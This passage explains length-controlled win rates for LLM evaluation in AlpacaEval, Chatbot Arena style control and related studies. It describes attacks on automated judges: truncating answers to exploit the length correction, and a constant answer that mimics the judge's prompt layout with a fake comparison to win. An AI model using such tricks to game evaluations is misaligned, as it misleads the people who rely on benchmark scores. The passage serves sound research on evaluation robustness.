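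Controlling for length moved some models many places in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. An open Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models that had gone through preference training, perhaps because their developers had been optimizing for AlpacaEval.

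Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to pick longer answers, so agreement with their votes can't show that it is right to remove all of length's influence. If the aim is to predict those votes, the best correction would reduce the judge's preference for length only until it matches the voters' preference.

### Exploiting the correction

A correction that favors short answers creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues tried one such attack on their own method. They took a set of GPT-4's answers, kept the few that were about as long as the baseline's but much better, and cut the rest to a few characters.

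To see why this might work, suppose 95% of the answers are cut and win 1% of the time, while the other 5% match the baseline's length and win 60% of the time. The raw win rate is about 4%. If we ignore instruction difficulty, the regression can fit both groups exactly with a model term of 0.4 and a length coefficient of 5. This fit attributes the cut answers' lower win rate entirely to length, so the controlled win rate is 60%.

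The real attack was less effective but still worked. Length control raised the truncated answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers therefore added regularization, a penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model itself. This reduced the controlled win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

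Zheng and colleagues found a more serious attack, in which a program gives the same answer to every instruction. Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. But they also wrote one that imitates the layout of the judge's instructions and inserts a fake comparison between two empty answers. GPT-4 tends to pick the first of two identical answers, and the fake comparison makes that choice count as a win for the program.

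| Answers | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Constant answer, written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant answer, with an optimized prefix | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The main weakness is the judge, which scored the constant answer highly even before any correction. But length control raised the scores further, by 17 points for the handwritten version, because the answer was short. The regression assumes that a short answer would have done better at the baseline's length. That may be reasonable for a terse reply to the question, but not for text that doesn't address it.

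### Two simpler adjustments

The length-balanced win rate is the equally weighted average of two win rates: one on the instructions where the tested model wrote the longer answer, and one on those where it wrote the shorter answer. For example, if a model wins 62% of the 700 instructions where its answer is longer and 30% of the 105 where its answer is shorter, its raw win rate is 58% and its length-balanced win rate is 46%.

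This method is easy to understand, but the smaller group can be tiny. If a model wrote the shorter answer only 20 times, those 20 verdicts would determine half of its score. An attacker can also choose which answers go into each group. If the attacker leaves intact a few excellent answers that are slightly longer than the baseline's, those few can earn almost half of the maximum score.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a factor that grows with the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several versions and found that dividing by a logistic function of that difference worked best.

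| Test | Raw | Controlled | Balanced | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Relative variation when prompted for length | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncation | 0.0 | 8.5 | 40.8 | 3.6 |

The length-normalized rate resists truncation better than the regression. It adjusts only for average length, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which answers to cut, and dividing a raw rate of 3.7% by a moderate factor still gives a low score. However, it doesn't behave like a win rate, because two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%. The researchers chose the regression because it estimates a specific quantity and did slightly better on the other two tests.

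### When the extra length is useful

The regression estimates the length coefficient from variation across one model's comparisons with the baseline. The coefficient is positive if the model wins more often where its answers are longer than the baseline's. Suppose the model writes more only where it has something useful to add, such as the advice about freezing bread. The judge prefers those answers for the advice, but the regression attributes the wins to length, so removing the length term removes the credit for the advice.

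This example fits Hu and colleagues' proposal to split perceived quality into desirability and information mass. They treat quality as proportional to the sum of the two and measure information mass with conditional entropy. Information mass usually grows with length, so a judge that prefers longer answers is often responding to the information in them.

Hu's team designed the AdapAlpaca benchmark to compare models fairly by matching the lengths of answers before a judge sees them. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with a reference in the same range.

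One way to check whether DPO's gains come from length is to compare models against references of similar length. DPO raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 4.7 points against the usual baseline and by 3.2 points against references of similar length. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained when the lengths were similar.

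Hu and colleagues also had 25 technology professionals and researchers judge both kinds of comparison. The models answered concisely, in detail, or following an "enhanced" prompt that called for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Tested answers | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, usual baseline | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
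| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 38.6% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 56.5% | 42.6% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 13.2% | 31.0% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 42.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 48.9% | 40.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% |

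The researchers conclude that length control is unreliable because the raw rate is closer than the controlled rate to people's verdicts against the usual baseline. But the controlled rate isn't meant to predict how people judge answers of different lengths, so this comparison is unfair and the last column is a better test.

By that standard, the controlled rate was accurate to within 4 points for detailed answers. But it overrated concise answers from Llama and Qwen, giving them 26% and 31% when people preferred them 7% and 9% of the time. It also underrated the enhanced answers. People preferred GPT-4's enhanced answers to references of similar length 58.9% of the time, so the prompt seems to have improved more than their length, but the controlled rate of 49.4% shows no improvement. The length control therefore seems to overcorrect, raising short answers and lowering good long ones too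 much.

The last column isn't an exact standard either. A 40-word answer and a 180-word reference fall in the same range, so concise answers may still have been much shorter than their references. GPT-4 also wrote the references to a word limit, which could have led it to pad some and leave things out of others.

### Answers far from the baseline's length

The controlled rate is least reliable when a model's answers are almost never as long as the baseline's. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers in each of the five length ranges against the usual baseline, whose answers averaged 364 words.

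| Word limit | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control works well through the first four ranges, where it shrinks the spread in win rates from 50 points to about 10. In the last range, the raw win rate falls by 4 points, but the controlled rate falls by 18.

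Part of the drop may be justified, because a model that has to write 900 words about a simple question will probably pad. But the regression also can't estimate the drop reliably when nearly every answer is much longer than the baseline's. The squashed length difference is then close to 1 almost everywhere, so the verdicts determine the sum of the model term and the length coefficient but barely constrain either one separately. A raw win rate of 67% requires a sum of about 0.7. The model term could be 0.7 and the length coefficient zero, for a controlled rate of 67%, or they could be −0.6 and 1.3, for a controlled rate of 35%. The choice between them depends on the regularization and the few answers that are closer to the baseline's length.

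A plot of score against length, like the frontiers in the reinforcement learning experiments, avoids this problem because it doesn't predict scores at lengths the model never produced.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human votes can get the same kind of correction. In August 2024, a few months after length-controlled AlpacaEval appeared, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced style control, which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Arena already used a Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a score for each model. Style control adds terms for length and formatting. With length alone, the chance that model A beats model B is

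$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right),$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

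Arena uses the same length coefficient $\gamma$ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each model. A single developer therefore has little influence over Arena's length correction, so truncating selected answers should be a much weaker attack there.

Length was the strongest style feature, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one normalized unit of extra length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The next table shows how some models' ranks changed under different controls.

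| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus up far more places than controlling for length did, even though length had the largest coefficient. Long answers often contain more lists and headings, so each control also captures some of the other's effect. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of features that occur together, including length and quality.

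LMSYS acknowledges this limitation, giving the example that explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better. The analysis uses votes on answers the models happened to write, so the length coefficient may include some of the value of such explanations. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length itself.

### Length adjustments in use in 2026

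Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without this adjustment, according to its announcement of a public dataset of past rankings. Its leaderboards for web development, images and video have no style-controlled version.

The correction may not carry over from one kind of task to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. In May 2026, Arena used the same kind of regression to correct two other biases, which appeared when it turned some ordinary chats into contests between two models. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage.

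Other leaderboards and experiments use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control for a leaderboard based on its users' preferences. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone.

Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare training methods. Im and colleagues and Khorasani and colleagues both reported length-controlled win rates in 2026. AlpacaEval is less useful for ranking the strongest models, because its standard baseline is a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had already reached a win rate of 69.5% in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

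### Preference is not correctness

AlpacaEval's judge and Arena's voters have no reference answer to check against, so a wrong answer can beat an equally long correct one if it is more persuasive. Length control doesn't change that. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws, and found that the ratings of answers with factual errors were biased.

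The same regression can control for length when measuring accuracy. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI applied it to small models that answer questions about images. At equal answer length, models trained on its selected data were 17.55 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the original data. Because the measure is accuracy, a judge's preference for long or short answers can't explain the gain.

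Some models' answers differ too much in length to compare at equal length. DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and was right 69.1% of the time, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and was right 70.4% of the time. The distributions of their answer lengths overlapped by only 2.2%, too little to match the two models by length. Qwen's long answers include the reasoning it uses to reach a result, and there is almost no data on how accurate it would be without that reasoning.
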